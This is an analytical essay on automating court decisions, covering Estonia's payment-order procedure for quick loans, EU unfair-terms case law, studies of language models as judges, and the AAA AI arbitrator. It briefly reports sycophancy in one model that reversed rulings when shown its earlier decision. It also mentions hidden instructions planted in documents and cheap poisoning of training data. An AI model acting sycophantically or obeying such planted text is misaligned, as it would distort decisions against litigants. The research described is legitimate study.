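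In March 2014 Estonia's Supreme Court warned that people who take out quick loans typically know little about the law, so many would never use its protection. It asked the legislature for an explicit limit on interest and for official supervision of lenders, according to Tarvis and Volens (2025), in *Krediidivõimelisuse hindamise kohustuse täitmise kontroll maksekäsu kiirmenetluses*. In 2018 the legislature barred excessive penalty rates and loans above the maximum cost of credit from the payment procedure. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that lenders must prove in this procedure too that they lent responsibly, and that the court must check this even if the borrower says nothing.

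Nobody could follow that ruling under the existing rules. Villu Kõve, the Supreme Court's chief justice, explained why to two parliamentary committees on 4 May 2026 (Riigikogu, 2026). Issuing a payment order is part of the administration of justice, but court officials run the procedure, and they are not allowed to decide the merits of a claim. Several county courts therefore decided generally not to process consumer credit claims, and thousands of claims went unprocessed in 2025.

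The courts now sometimes ask a lender for the loan contract, according to a University of Tartu study for the Ministry of Justice (Kalamees, Sein and Saare, 2025, *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*). The contract shows the terms of the loan, but not whether the borrower could afford it.

Maris Juha, another judge at Härmand's court, described a typical case in the ERR News article *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*. A lender justifies a loan by saying the monthly payments are less than half of the borrower's income. Some lenders look up that income in the tax authority's records and ask for nothing else, not even a bank statement.

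Suppose Mari Kask earns €1,200 a month and takes out a loan with payments of €500. She also pays €350 in rent and €400 on older loans. The new payment is less than half her income, but she has

€1,200 − €350 − €400 − €500 = −€50

left before she buys any food. The tax record is accurate, and a program could confirm it in a second. It would still miss the rent and the older loans, because the lender never asked about them.

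### What the Court of Justice requires

Under Article 6 of the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. Article 7 requires member states to provide effective means of stopping businesses from using such terms. The directive contains no rules of court procedure, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has worked out in a long series of cases what national courts must do.

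In *Océano* (2000), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court may examine of its own motion whether a contract term is unfair, without waiting for the consumer to complain. In *Pannon* (2009), it made this a duty once the court has the necessary facts and law before it. Consumers often do not know that a term is unfair, so they cannot be expected to object, and only someone outside the contract can correct the imbalance. This conflicts with the order for payment, which treats a defendant's silence as a sign that the claim is undisputed.

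*Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10, 2012) applied the principle to payment orders. A Spanish bank had lent a man €30,000 for a car, with penalty interest of 29% a year if he paid late. The judge who received the bank's application thought the penalty unfair, but Spanish law did not let him examine it unless the borrower objected. The Court of Justice held that this breached the directive. A judge who has the necessary facts and legal information must be able to refuse the part of the claim that depends on an unfair term. Otherwise, a business could deprive consumers of protection by applying for a payment order instead of suing.

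Kalamees and colleagues read the judgment narrowly. In their view, the judge must have the power to examine a term that appears in the file, but does not have to look for a contract that nobody has submitted.

In *Finanmadrid* (C-49/14, 2016), a borrower and his three guarantors neither paid a lender nor responded to the court. A court registrar, who was not a judge, closed the case with a decree that the lender could enforce. The registrar could pass a case to a judge but did not have to. When the lender applied for enforcement, the judge could not examine the contract either, because the decree had the force of a final judgment. The Court of Justice held that if the official who handles the original application has no power to examine the contract's terms, the judge who handles enforcement must have that power.

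The first case therefore requires that a judge who has the contract be free to act on it, and the second requires that a judge be able to examine the terms at some stage. Estonia's procedure fits badly with both requirements because the creditor does not have to attach the contract, an assistant judge holds much the same position as the Spanish registrar, and the creditor can take the order directly to a bailiff. Having software issue the order instead of the assistant judge would not change the *Finanmadrid* problem.

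A state can partly avoid the problem by making it easy for the consumer to object, since an objection brings the case before a judge. In a 2018 case brought by the lender Profi Credit Polska, the Court of Justice considered Polish borrowers likely to be deterred from objecting because they had only two weeks to do so, had to supply grounds and evidence, and had to pay three quarters of the court fee. In *EOS Slovensko*, a week later, it found that even 15 days and a duty to give reasons created a real risk that consumers would not object. Estonia also allows 15 days but requires no reasons, so its rules are less demanding than those the court has rejected, but it is not clear that the court would accept them.

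In *Bondora* (2019), an Estonian lender used the EU's cross-border payment procedure against borrowers in Spain, where a national rule prevented the court from considering the contract. The Court of Justice held that a court must be able to ask the lender for the contract. A Spanish judge can therefore demand it from an Estonian lender, but Estonia's code does not clearly let an Estonian court do so in the domestic procedure.

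All these judgments concern unfair terms. The Court of Justice also expects national courts to check on their own initiative whether a lender assessed the borrower's ability to repay, but it has not yet decided whether this duty applies to payment orders. Estonia's Supreme Court went further than the European case law in 2023. Jüri Puust, a Swedbank lawyer who spoke for the Estonian Banking Association in May 2026, complained that Estonia was getting ahead of that case law.

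### A correct petition for an unfair charge

Suppose Kask's loan has the same penalty rate as the Spanish car loan. She still owes €2,000, all of it due, at an ordinary interest rate of 8%. The contract charges 29% a year on late payments, and she is a year late. The penalty is

0.29 × €2,000 = €580,

and the lender files a petition for €2,580. It has filled in every field honestly. The limits of the Estonian procedure, with the rates that Kõve gave the committees, produce these results:

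- The total of €2,580 is below the €8,000 ceiling.
- The additions of €580 are less than the original debt of €2,000.
- The penalty rate of 29% is below three times the statutory rate of 11.5%, which is 34.5%.
- The yearly cost of the credit is below the legal maximum of 46.86%. This figure assumes that the borrower pays on time, so it leaves out the penalty.

The petition passes. If Kask does not object, the order covers the full sum.

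A judge who had the contract would first establish that Kask borrowed as a consumer, and that the penalty was in the lender's standard terms and she had not negotiated it. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The judge would therefore compare the €580 with the €230 Kask would owe at the statutory rate, ask what the delay had cost the lender, and check whether another fee already covered the same delay. The judge would also consider whether Kask would have agreed to 29% if the lender had negotiated with her fairly.

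The lender might reply that many of its borrowers pay late and that only a high penalty makes them pay. The judge could accept part of this argument. A penalty of 29% is not always unfair, so a program cannot settle the question by comparing the penalty with a fixed limit.

If the judge finds the term unfair, it is removed from the contract. The Spanish judge in *Banco Español* had reduced the penalty from 29% to 19%, but the Court of Justice did not allow this. A lender who risks only a reduction has little reason to stop using such terms.

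The Riigikogu could lower its limit to twice the statutory rate, or 23%. Kask's penalty would then fail the formal check. But a lender could charge 22% and add a monthly fee for managing late accounts, and somebody would have to notice the fee and decide whether it was fair.

### The lenders' objections

Lenders and debt collectors warned that the claims would move to the ordinary courts. Merle Laurimäe, who runs the debt collector Julianus Inkasso, told the committees that the planned changes would affect about 25,000 to 30,000 claims a year. That is 55% to 66% of the 45,566 petitions filed in 2020, so consumer credit probably made up more than half of the procedure's caseload. If all these claims became lawsuits, Estonia's 164 county court judges would each receive an average of about 150 to 180 more cases a year, and those who hear civil cases would receive even more.

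Argo Virkebau, whose company owns a collection agency, told ERR News that there could be ten times as much work and years of delay, and that fees for a lawsuit were around 20 times higher for the debtor. He has an obvious interest in a cheap procedure, but he is probably right that work, delays and costs would increase, if not by how much. Anu Uritam of the Estonian Association of Judges also thought the government's proposals on consumer credit could increase the courts' workload.

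Many of the claims may never become lawsuits, however, because a lender that knows a judge will examine how it assessed Kask's finances has a reason to settle with her or give up the interest. Jonna Pechter, the head of Bigbank, expected that lenders would often recover only the original loan in court, and that the business of lending small sums after a quick look at a register would disappear. But according to Baltic News, quick lenders told Estonia's public broadcaster that they could adapt, and asked for clear, automatic checks of responsible lending.

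In *DSK Bank*, the Court of Justice held that practical difficulties such as a heavy workload do not justify leaving the fairness of a contract term undecided. Estonia's courts would therefore still have to examine terms if the number of cases rose sharply, and they would need more judges or a different procedure to do so.

Martin Länts of the industry group FinanceEstonia argued that a large share of the claims had been well founded, and that borrowers who lose a lawsuit pay more than they would have under a payment order. He is right about the costs, since Kask will owe the expenses of a lawsuit on top of the €580 if a judge finds her penalty fair. But nobody can know how many of the earlier claims were well founded, because the procedure never examined the contracts.

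His colleague Katri Tomson objected that officials were judging the whole credit market by the loans that end up in court. The objection is reasonable against anyone who concludes from these cases that Estonian lenders are generally irresponsible. It matters less for the payment procedure, which deals only with loans that have gone wrong.

### The reform and its uncertain result

When the courts stopped processing the claims, Minister of Justice Liisa Pakosta told ERR News that a reform under way would use artificial intelligence to screen loan applicants, and that a register would record people's existing loans. She wanted to stop lenders from collecting loans they had issued improperly.

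The government's bill to speed up court proceedings, as it stood in May 2026, mainly used a simpler method, which was to limit what a lender could claim in the payment procedure. The lender could claim only the original loan plus either interest at the statutory rate, which was 2.15% at the time, or penalty interest at the statutory rate for late payment, which Kõve put at 11.5%. It would have to sue for any higher interest or fees in the contract. Kõve explained that a lender charging more than 11.5% must prove that it lent responsibly, and since the payment procedure cannot test that proof, the lender should not be able to claim the higher rate there.

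These rates are easy to confuse. At the committee sitting, a member asked whether lenders could still claim interest of up to 46.86%, and a ministry official replied that interest and penalties together must not exceed that figure. A banker and the chief justice had to explain that 46.86% was the maximum for a loan contract and that the limit for the payment procedure was much lower.

The limit would cost some lenders far more than others. At 11.5%, a year's interest on €2,000 is €230. Länts said that Estonian banks charged 12.27% on their average consumer loan in March 2026. That would be about €245, so an average bank would lose €15. A lender charging the maximum of 46.86% would lose €707. This comparison understates the banks' loss, because the bill allowed only 2.15% for the time before a borrower falls behind.

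Tomson objected that, under the bill, one loan could lead to two cases, a payment order for the original sum and a lawsuit for the remaining interest, which would do little to speed up the courts. Tomson also objected that the bill treated every lender as if it had broken the rules. This second objection is weaker, because a lender that assessed its borrower properly keeps its right to the interest but has to prove its case to a judge, as it would for any disputed claim.

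The bill would also have allowed AI in the procedure and let the minister set the criteria. Puust thought that only the Riigikogu could make rules of court procedure, and said nobody knew how the system would work or what data it would process. To check whether Kask could afford her loan, for example, a program would need something like her bank statements, which may also reveal her illnesses or her religion.

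Siim Juks, who represented an association of lenders, told the committees that Estonian court decisions on responsible lending varied from one extreme to the other, and that there was no agreed method for assessing a borrower's ability to repay. If he is right, the ministry, which would have programmed the check under the bill, would have had to invent the standard.

A parliamentary committee was still preparing the bill on 2 June 2026, according to the Riigikogu's *PÕSK protokoll nr 170* (2026). The Riigikogu later passed it by 56 votes to 8. Its announcement covers court fees, the management of the courts and the number of judges, but doesn't mention payment orders or AI, so it is uncertain whether the limit on interest survived the amendments and whether the courts have resumed processing these claims. If the May version did become law, officials or software would check only the sums and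 rates in the lender's petition. Nobody would assess whether Kask could afford the loan unless the lender sued her for more.

Two other measures concern lending itself. The credit information register was approved on 10 June, according to *Maris Lauri* (2026), a statement by the Estonian political party Reformierakond. Latvia and Lithuania already have one. A lender who consulted such a register would have seen the €400 a month that Kask was paying on older loans, though probably not her rent. On 11 June, Riigikantselei's *Seaduseelnõu algatamine* (2026) sent the Riigikogu a bill to implement the EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026.

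It is disputed whether courts may fill any gap the new laws leave. In a case before the Supreme Court, the Chancellor of Justice (Õiguskantsler), who reviews whether Estonian laws are constitutional, argued that judges cannot go against the clear wording of a statute and that the Riigikogu must create the protection consumers need. But in a second Profi Credit Polska judgment in 2019, the Court of Justice told national judges to set aside rules that prevent them from examining unfair terms. Kalamees and colleagues think this ruling applies only to judges who give default judgments, which would leave Estonia's assistant judges without a clear instruction.

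### Which claims suit a formal check

The trouble with consumer loans suggests three questions to ask about any claim before a court lets software decide it:

1. Are the conditions complete? The program should check everything on which the right to payment depends.
2. Does the court get the data from somebody other than the claimant, such as a public register?
3. Can the program apply every condition without evaluating anything or exercising discretion?

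| Claim | Complete conditions | Independent data | No evaluation or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoice | Yes, if nobody disputes the work | Rarely, because the seller supplies the facts | Yes, if nobody disputes the work |
| Consumer loan | No, because fairness and ability to repay are missing | Partly, from tax records and a credit register | No |
| Defective product | No, because the cause of the defect is missing | No, each side supplies its own evidence | No |
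| Child maintenance | Nearly, for a fixed base amount | For parentage, but not for payments already made | Yes for a fixed amount, no if the parent cannot afford it |

None of the four claims passes completely, but they fail for different reasons. With an unpaid invoice, the court has only the seller's word that the work was done, but the customer knows whether it was and can easily object.

An objection protects Kask much less. She knows that she borrowed the money and paid late, so the claim looks correct to her, and she may not know that a court could strike out the penalty. According to Puust, the Tartu study recommended a longer deadline and a simpler form. These would help people who know they have a defence, but would do little for people who don't know they have one, which is why the Court of Justice wants a judge to look at the terms even when the consumer doesn't object.

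A buyer who refuses to pay for a new washing machine because it leaks knows why he is objecting. Once he objects, the court has to find out whether the machine was faulty or he installed it badly. A formal check can identify the case as disputed and pass it on, but it cannot decide it.

A program can apply a fixed amount of child maintenance. If the parent then says he can't afford it, somebody has to weigh his income against the child's needs, and two careful judges might reach different sums.

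A legislature can also narrow a claim so that a formal check can decide it. A fixed amount of maintenance removes the need to assess what each child costs, and the Estonian limit on interest would have removed most of the need to examine a lender's terms and conduct. Arithmetic is then enough to decide what remains of the claim. The drawback is that a lender that had assessed Kask's finances properly would have to bring a lawsuit for interest she did owe.

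## How well language models decide disputed cases

A language model can write a judgment in a disputed case such as Tamm's claim against the garage over the missing oil. Whether a court could rely on that judgment depends on four separate things:

- Agreement with judges: would most judges reach the same result?
- Legal correctness: does the judgment use the right rule and apply it properly?
- Consistency: would Tamm win again if the court ran the same file a second time, or if he had worded his claim differently?
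- Fact-finding: does the judgment establish, from conflicting accounts, what happened to the oil?

A model can do well on one measure, such as agreement with judges, and badly on another, such as legal correctness or consistency. Judges sometimes agree on a result that is legally wrong, so a model that matches them can be wrong too. A program that always ruled for the garage in disputes over car repairs would be perfectly consistent, but it would decide some of those cases wrongly.

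### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Holger Spamann of Harvard and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin published that experiment in 2016.

The experiment varied two things. An earlier ruling either supported the lower court's decision or contradicted it, and the material portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. This gives four versions of the case. To measure the effect of precedent, one compares how often the appeal judges upheld the decision in each situation:

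effect = (share upheld when precedent supports the decision) − (share upheld when precedent contradicts it).

The effect of sympathy is measured by comparing decisions under a sympathetic and an unsympathetic portrayal of the defendant. In theory, precedent should have a large effect and sympathy none, because guilt does not depend on whether the defendant is likeable. GPT-4o came close to this, as its decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges did the opposite. Law students who took part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, without success. They call it a "formalist judge", meaning one that applies the legal rule and ignores everything else.

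The human side of the comparison includes only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions, so each effect compares about 15 judges with 16. Chance alone can produce a difference of up to 35 percentage points between groups of that size. The judges may therefore have given precedent a good deal of weight without the experiment detecting it. The evidence that sympathy influenced them is stronger, because that effect was large enough to detect even with so few judges.

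Posner and Saran's next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as the legal blog Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in an accident. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard.

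A rule fixes the answer in advance, while a standard leaves more to the judge. The traditional American rule, for example, applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under a standard, the judge might have to apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. Suppose two friends, a driver and a passenger, live in a state with unlimited damages and crash in one that caps them. The rule limits the passenger to the capped sum, but the standard requires the judge to weigh the friends' home against the place of the crash.

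GPT-5 scored 100%. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges' results were inconsistent and that some judges made factual or legal errors. The perfect score is more convincing for the rule than for the standard, because two careful judges can weigh the same connections differently, and marking one of them wrong assumes that the standard had only one right answer.

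### When a rule should bend

The results of Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's AI research could show either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the software, according to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

One interpretation is that models apply the law more evenly than judges do. Nobody should lose a case because the judge dislikes them, and the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal had nothing to do with the legal question. Another is that experienced judges notice when a rule would produce an injustice its makers did not intend, and models miss it. Posner made this point by asking his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, who may have followed the precedent simply because it was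 binding.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the second reading more directly. They compared GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions on short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness.

For example, a tenant might have to contest a rent increase within 30 days but do so on day 31 because the court's website was down on day 30. Most people would give weight to both the deadline and the excuse, but the models did not balance the two. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider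 sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

It is hard to write instructions for a language model that decides court cases, because neither "follow the law" nor "be fair" produces the mixture of law and fairness that judges apply. The difficulty is mainly with exceptions that nobody has written down yet. If a statute extends the deadline when the court's website fails, a model that follows the law should also apply the extension.

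Which reading fits better also depends on the claim. For a late fee or a fixed deadline, parties mostly want to know in advance where they stand, so strictness is useful. Kask's 29% penalty is different because the legal test is whether the term is unfair, so a judge who weighs her circumstances is still applying the rule.

### Agreement and correctness

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), published in Justice Quarterly, compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Compared with the judges' own sentences, the models' sentences varied much less and were closer to the judges' average.

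The paper treats the judges' average as a minimal standard and argues that a model that beats the judges on it is closer to any plausible right answer. That does not quite follow. Suppose the judges' sentences average 6 years with a standard deviation of 2, and a model always gives 7 years. If the right sentence is *θ*, the average squared error is

(6 − *θ*)² + 2² for a judge, and (7 − *θ*)² for the model.

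If the right sentence is 6 years, the model does better, with an error of 1 against the judges' 4. If the judges as a group are too harsh and the right sentence is 4 years, the model does worse, with an error of 9 against their 8. Low variation helps a model as long as its average is no further from the right answer than the judges' average.

Exams test legal correctness more directly, because experts mark the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. On average, the models got 72% of the facts right, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The best models, notably GPT-4.1 from April 2025, wrote texts that looked like real judicial documents at first glance, and one examiner feared that such a text could mislead a lawyer.

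The average includes weaker models, so it understates how well the best one did. It is still far below GPT-5's perfect score, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. The American experiment required deciding one legal question with a limited set of possible answers. The exam required writing a whole legal document under Polish law, and the models' training data probably contained much less about Polish law than about American law.

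### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to rewrite each as three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case which party should win.

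They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. In principle this should produce the same text every time, but companies run their models on many computers at once, and tiny rounding differences between calculations may change a word and then the result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. All three versions date from 2024. On a smaller set of 50 questions, o1 changed its answer on 28%, although its temperature was fixed at a higher value. These figures are minimums. If a model gives the less common answer once in a hundred runs, the chance of seeing it in 20 runs is

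1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

This result is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary much less than people, because people vary a great deal on hard cases. Even if every unstable question had split ten to ten, two of Gemini's runs would have disagreed on about 27% of all the questions, whereas two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one disagree two thirds of the time. The comparison is biased in the models' favour, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose these cases because the judges disagreed, and nobody asked one judge the same question 20 times.

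A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A judge who received one of these drafts could not tell that another run would have favoured the other side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this with the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody question by tossing a coin. Posner made a similar point about close cases in his lecture: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

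The models also agreed with the real courts only about half the time: 53.9% for GPT-4o, 52.9% for Claude and 46.4% for Gemini. None of these rates differs clearly from chance when each question is counted once, which gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance, but their margin of about one point treats all 10,000 answers from a model as independent, although the 20 answers to each question are mostly repetitions. The low agreement counts less against the models because the judges had split on these cases too.

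### Wording, order and the better advocate

Real parties would send a court differently worded texts. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond when only the form of the question changes. American judges often ask how ordinary people would understand a word, and in one federal appeal a judge asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

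Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4, released in 2023, and 14 models that anyone can download on 138 invented insurance disputes. They worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. One version ended in "yes or no?", another in "no or yes?", and others asked whether the customer was *not* covered or whether the model disagreed that he was. These slight changes could produce completely different conclusions. At best, the models' answers correlated moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same disputes in an earlier study.

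An insurer that could choose how the question was worded could try several versions and submit the one that favoured it. A court can prevent this by writing the question itself, but it can't control how the parties word their arguments.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much advocates' arguments affect a model's decision. They used 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 arguments. In each trial, the researchers gave a model one argument per side, always from different advocates, and asked it to decide the case. They tested 20 set-ups as judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as separate set-ups.

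Each advocate argued for either side at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p* = 50 / 200 = 0.25, the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. Every judge favoured some advocates over others. In the most unequal pairing, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. It won roughly two thirds to four fifths of the time when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025.

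A good judge should respond to better arguments, so the ideal persuadability is not zero. To separate substance from style, Suttle and Lillis had the same advocate argue both sides but gave only one side a summary of the lawyers' real arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Substance therefore explains some of an advocate's success, and fluent writing may explain much of the rest. The main experiment had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people would have resisted the better advocate more than the models did.

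A low persuadability score can also mean that the model could not follow the arguments. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored lowest when set to minimal reasoning. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the model changed its choice of winner in 58% of trials, about as often as a coin toss would.

Reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in 16 to 18% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026. Some of this is ordinary randomness. Without any arguments, Gemini with the larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer in 92% of runs, so two runs would differ in roughly 8 to 15% of cases even if the order stayed the same, and reversing it may have had no effect. The same estimate for Claude is only 3 to 6%, well below the 18% that Suttle and Lillis observed. A court could guard against order effects fairly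 cheaply by running each case in both orders and sending it to a human judge if the results differed.

One-sided arguments swayed some models more than others. Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 to 18% of trials when it saw the new argument but not its earlier decision, and in 55 to 66% when it saw both. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in fewer than 20% of trials whether or not they saw their earlier decisions. A court that let the losing party ask the same model to reconsider could therefore get very different results depending on which model it used.

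All of these were open attempts to persuade. A dishonest party might instead hide instructions to the software in a document, or try to influence the model before any lawsuit begins. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* cited research by Google scientists suggesting that a person could plant false material in a model's training data for as little as $60.

### Conflicting testimony

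The experiments cover agreement, correctness and consistency, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

| Experiment | Newest named model | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran, war crimes appeal | GPT-4o (2024) | Agreement with judges, use of precedent |
| Silicon Formalism, car accident | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Agreement with judges, legal correctness |
| Katz and Zamir | Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Agreement with judges and laypeople, consistency |
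| *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Legal correctness |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | o1 (2024) | Consistency, agreement with courts |
| Purushothama and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) and 14 open models | Consistency, agreement with laypeople |
| Suttle and Lillis | Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Consistency, influence of advocates |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only 2026 model in the table, and companies have released stronger ones since. The failures of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are poor evidence of how the models a court could buy today would perform. They do show that a model can write fluent legal prose and still make unstable decisions, which is a reason to repeat the tests on any model before using it.

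None of these experiments measured whether a model can find out what happened. Each gave the models a finished statement of facts, and two took theirs from judgments in which a court had already decided whom to believe. In Tamm's case, the equivalent would be to tell the model that the mechanic forgot the oil and ask only what the garage owes.

Chinese tests have the same limit, because they supply the facts. In CAIL2018, a public dataset of more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, software must predict the charge, the relevant law and the prison term from the court's description of the facts. LawBench's sentencing questions, on which models did remarkably well, also provide the facts. A high score is useful evidence of how well a model gets from given facts to a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the model can decide disputed facts, for example when a defendant says he was somewhere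 else.

Studies of mock juries come closer to testing how language models decide disputed cases. Sun, Zappala and colleagues, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, repeated an experiment on human jurors using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 instead, varying details such as the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. Wills similarly tested whether the order of the evidence affected how GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (from December 2025) judged simplified criminal cases. Such experiments can reveal bias, but they can't show whether a verdict matches what happened, because the cases are invented.

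Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills a judge needs to find facts. The argument is convincing for hearings in which the judge has to notice an evasive answer and ask a better question. The Beijing judge who telephoned the elderly man learned things that no analysis of his written claim could have supplied. The argument is weaker when the judge only observes witnesses, because people are also poor at detecting lies from someone's manner.

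Researchers could measure fact-finding by staging an event, such as a repair with a known mistake, and paying some of the participants to lie about it. Judges and models would then question the same people and decide what happened. The researchers could score both against what happened, and would no longer have to treat the judges' opinion as the right answer.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

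One deployed system avoids the problem of live testimony by excluding cases that need it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private non-profit organisation that runs arbitrations, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that rely on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*).

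A case goes through four steps, which the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summary is correct.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

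Step 2, which lets the parties correct the software's summary, is a good safeguard against errors that can pass through the whole drafting system unnoticed. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra steel and the owner says she never ordered it. If the summary omits her email refusing the steel, she can correct it. But the parties do not see the draft award. If the software mistakes another of her emails for an order while drafting the award, she finds out only when the award is final, unless the arbitrator notices the mistake first.

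The system drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to sign, and the arbitrator has full authority over the result, so the decision is not fully automated. But the software proposes who should win, whereas the Shenzhen judges whom Liu and Li studied make an initial decision before the model writes the reasons. The AAA's chief technology officer said the idea was to "let the AI lead" and have a person review and validate the output, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. Another AAA representative told the law firm Akin Gump, in *International Arbitration*, that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award, which can be true even if software largely made the decision.

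The AAA's published results concern speed and cost. In October 2025 it reported that cases in early testing finished 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It also projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be 50% less time at the low end and 40% less at the high end. These figures don't show how often arbitrators change the draft, or whether they would have reached the same result without it.

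The AI arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there were no completed cases from which to judge its decisions. The requirement that both sides agree to use it probably slows uptake, because a party who expects to lose has little reason to choose a faster procedure.

The AAA nevertheless expects to extend the system to more complex fields such as consumer and employment law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A dispute about steel often leaves drawings, invoices and emails, but an employee who says her manager dismissed her for complaining may have only her account of a conversation against his. No experiment described here has tested whether a model can decide which account to believe.

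## Legal rules on who may judge and the right to a human decision

Even a language model that decided every disputed case correctly would need legal authority to bind the parties. Two versions of Tamm's quarrel with the garage help show who can have it. In one, he never answers the proposal for payment, and software orders him to pay €985 without anyone looking at the case. In the other, he sues the garage for €4,700 over the missing oil, and a language model decides the case without a judge.

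### Estonia's constitution

Section 146 of Estonia's constitution reserves the administration of justice to the courts. It doesn't specify who within a court may administer justice, and the legislature had let court officials take over some decisions. The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-29-13* (2014) limited this practice. A company had sued a man and lost, and he claimed €2,400 in legal fees. A law clerk at the county court awarded him €1,600. The company appealed, partly because no judge had set the amount.

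The justices agreed that only a judge could set the costs. Whoever sets them has to assess whether the lawyer's hours and hourly fee were reasonable and necessary in a case of that complexity. The order also settles a dispute about money between two private parties, and the winner can enforce it. The justices considered this to be administering justice, which they reserved for judges. Estonian judges hold office for life, can be removed only by a court judgment and have special protection against prosecution. A law clerk has none of these guarantees of independence.

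The company had been able to appeal to a judge, but the justices held that this did not make the rule valid, because a clerk is still not a judge even if the clerk's decision can be appealed. However, they thought a judge might not be needed if the law fixed exact rates, since setting the costs would then be a "technical and computational step".

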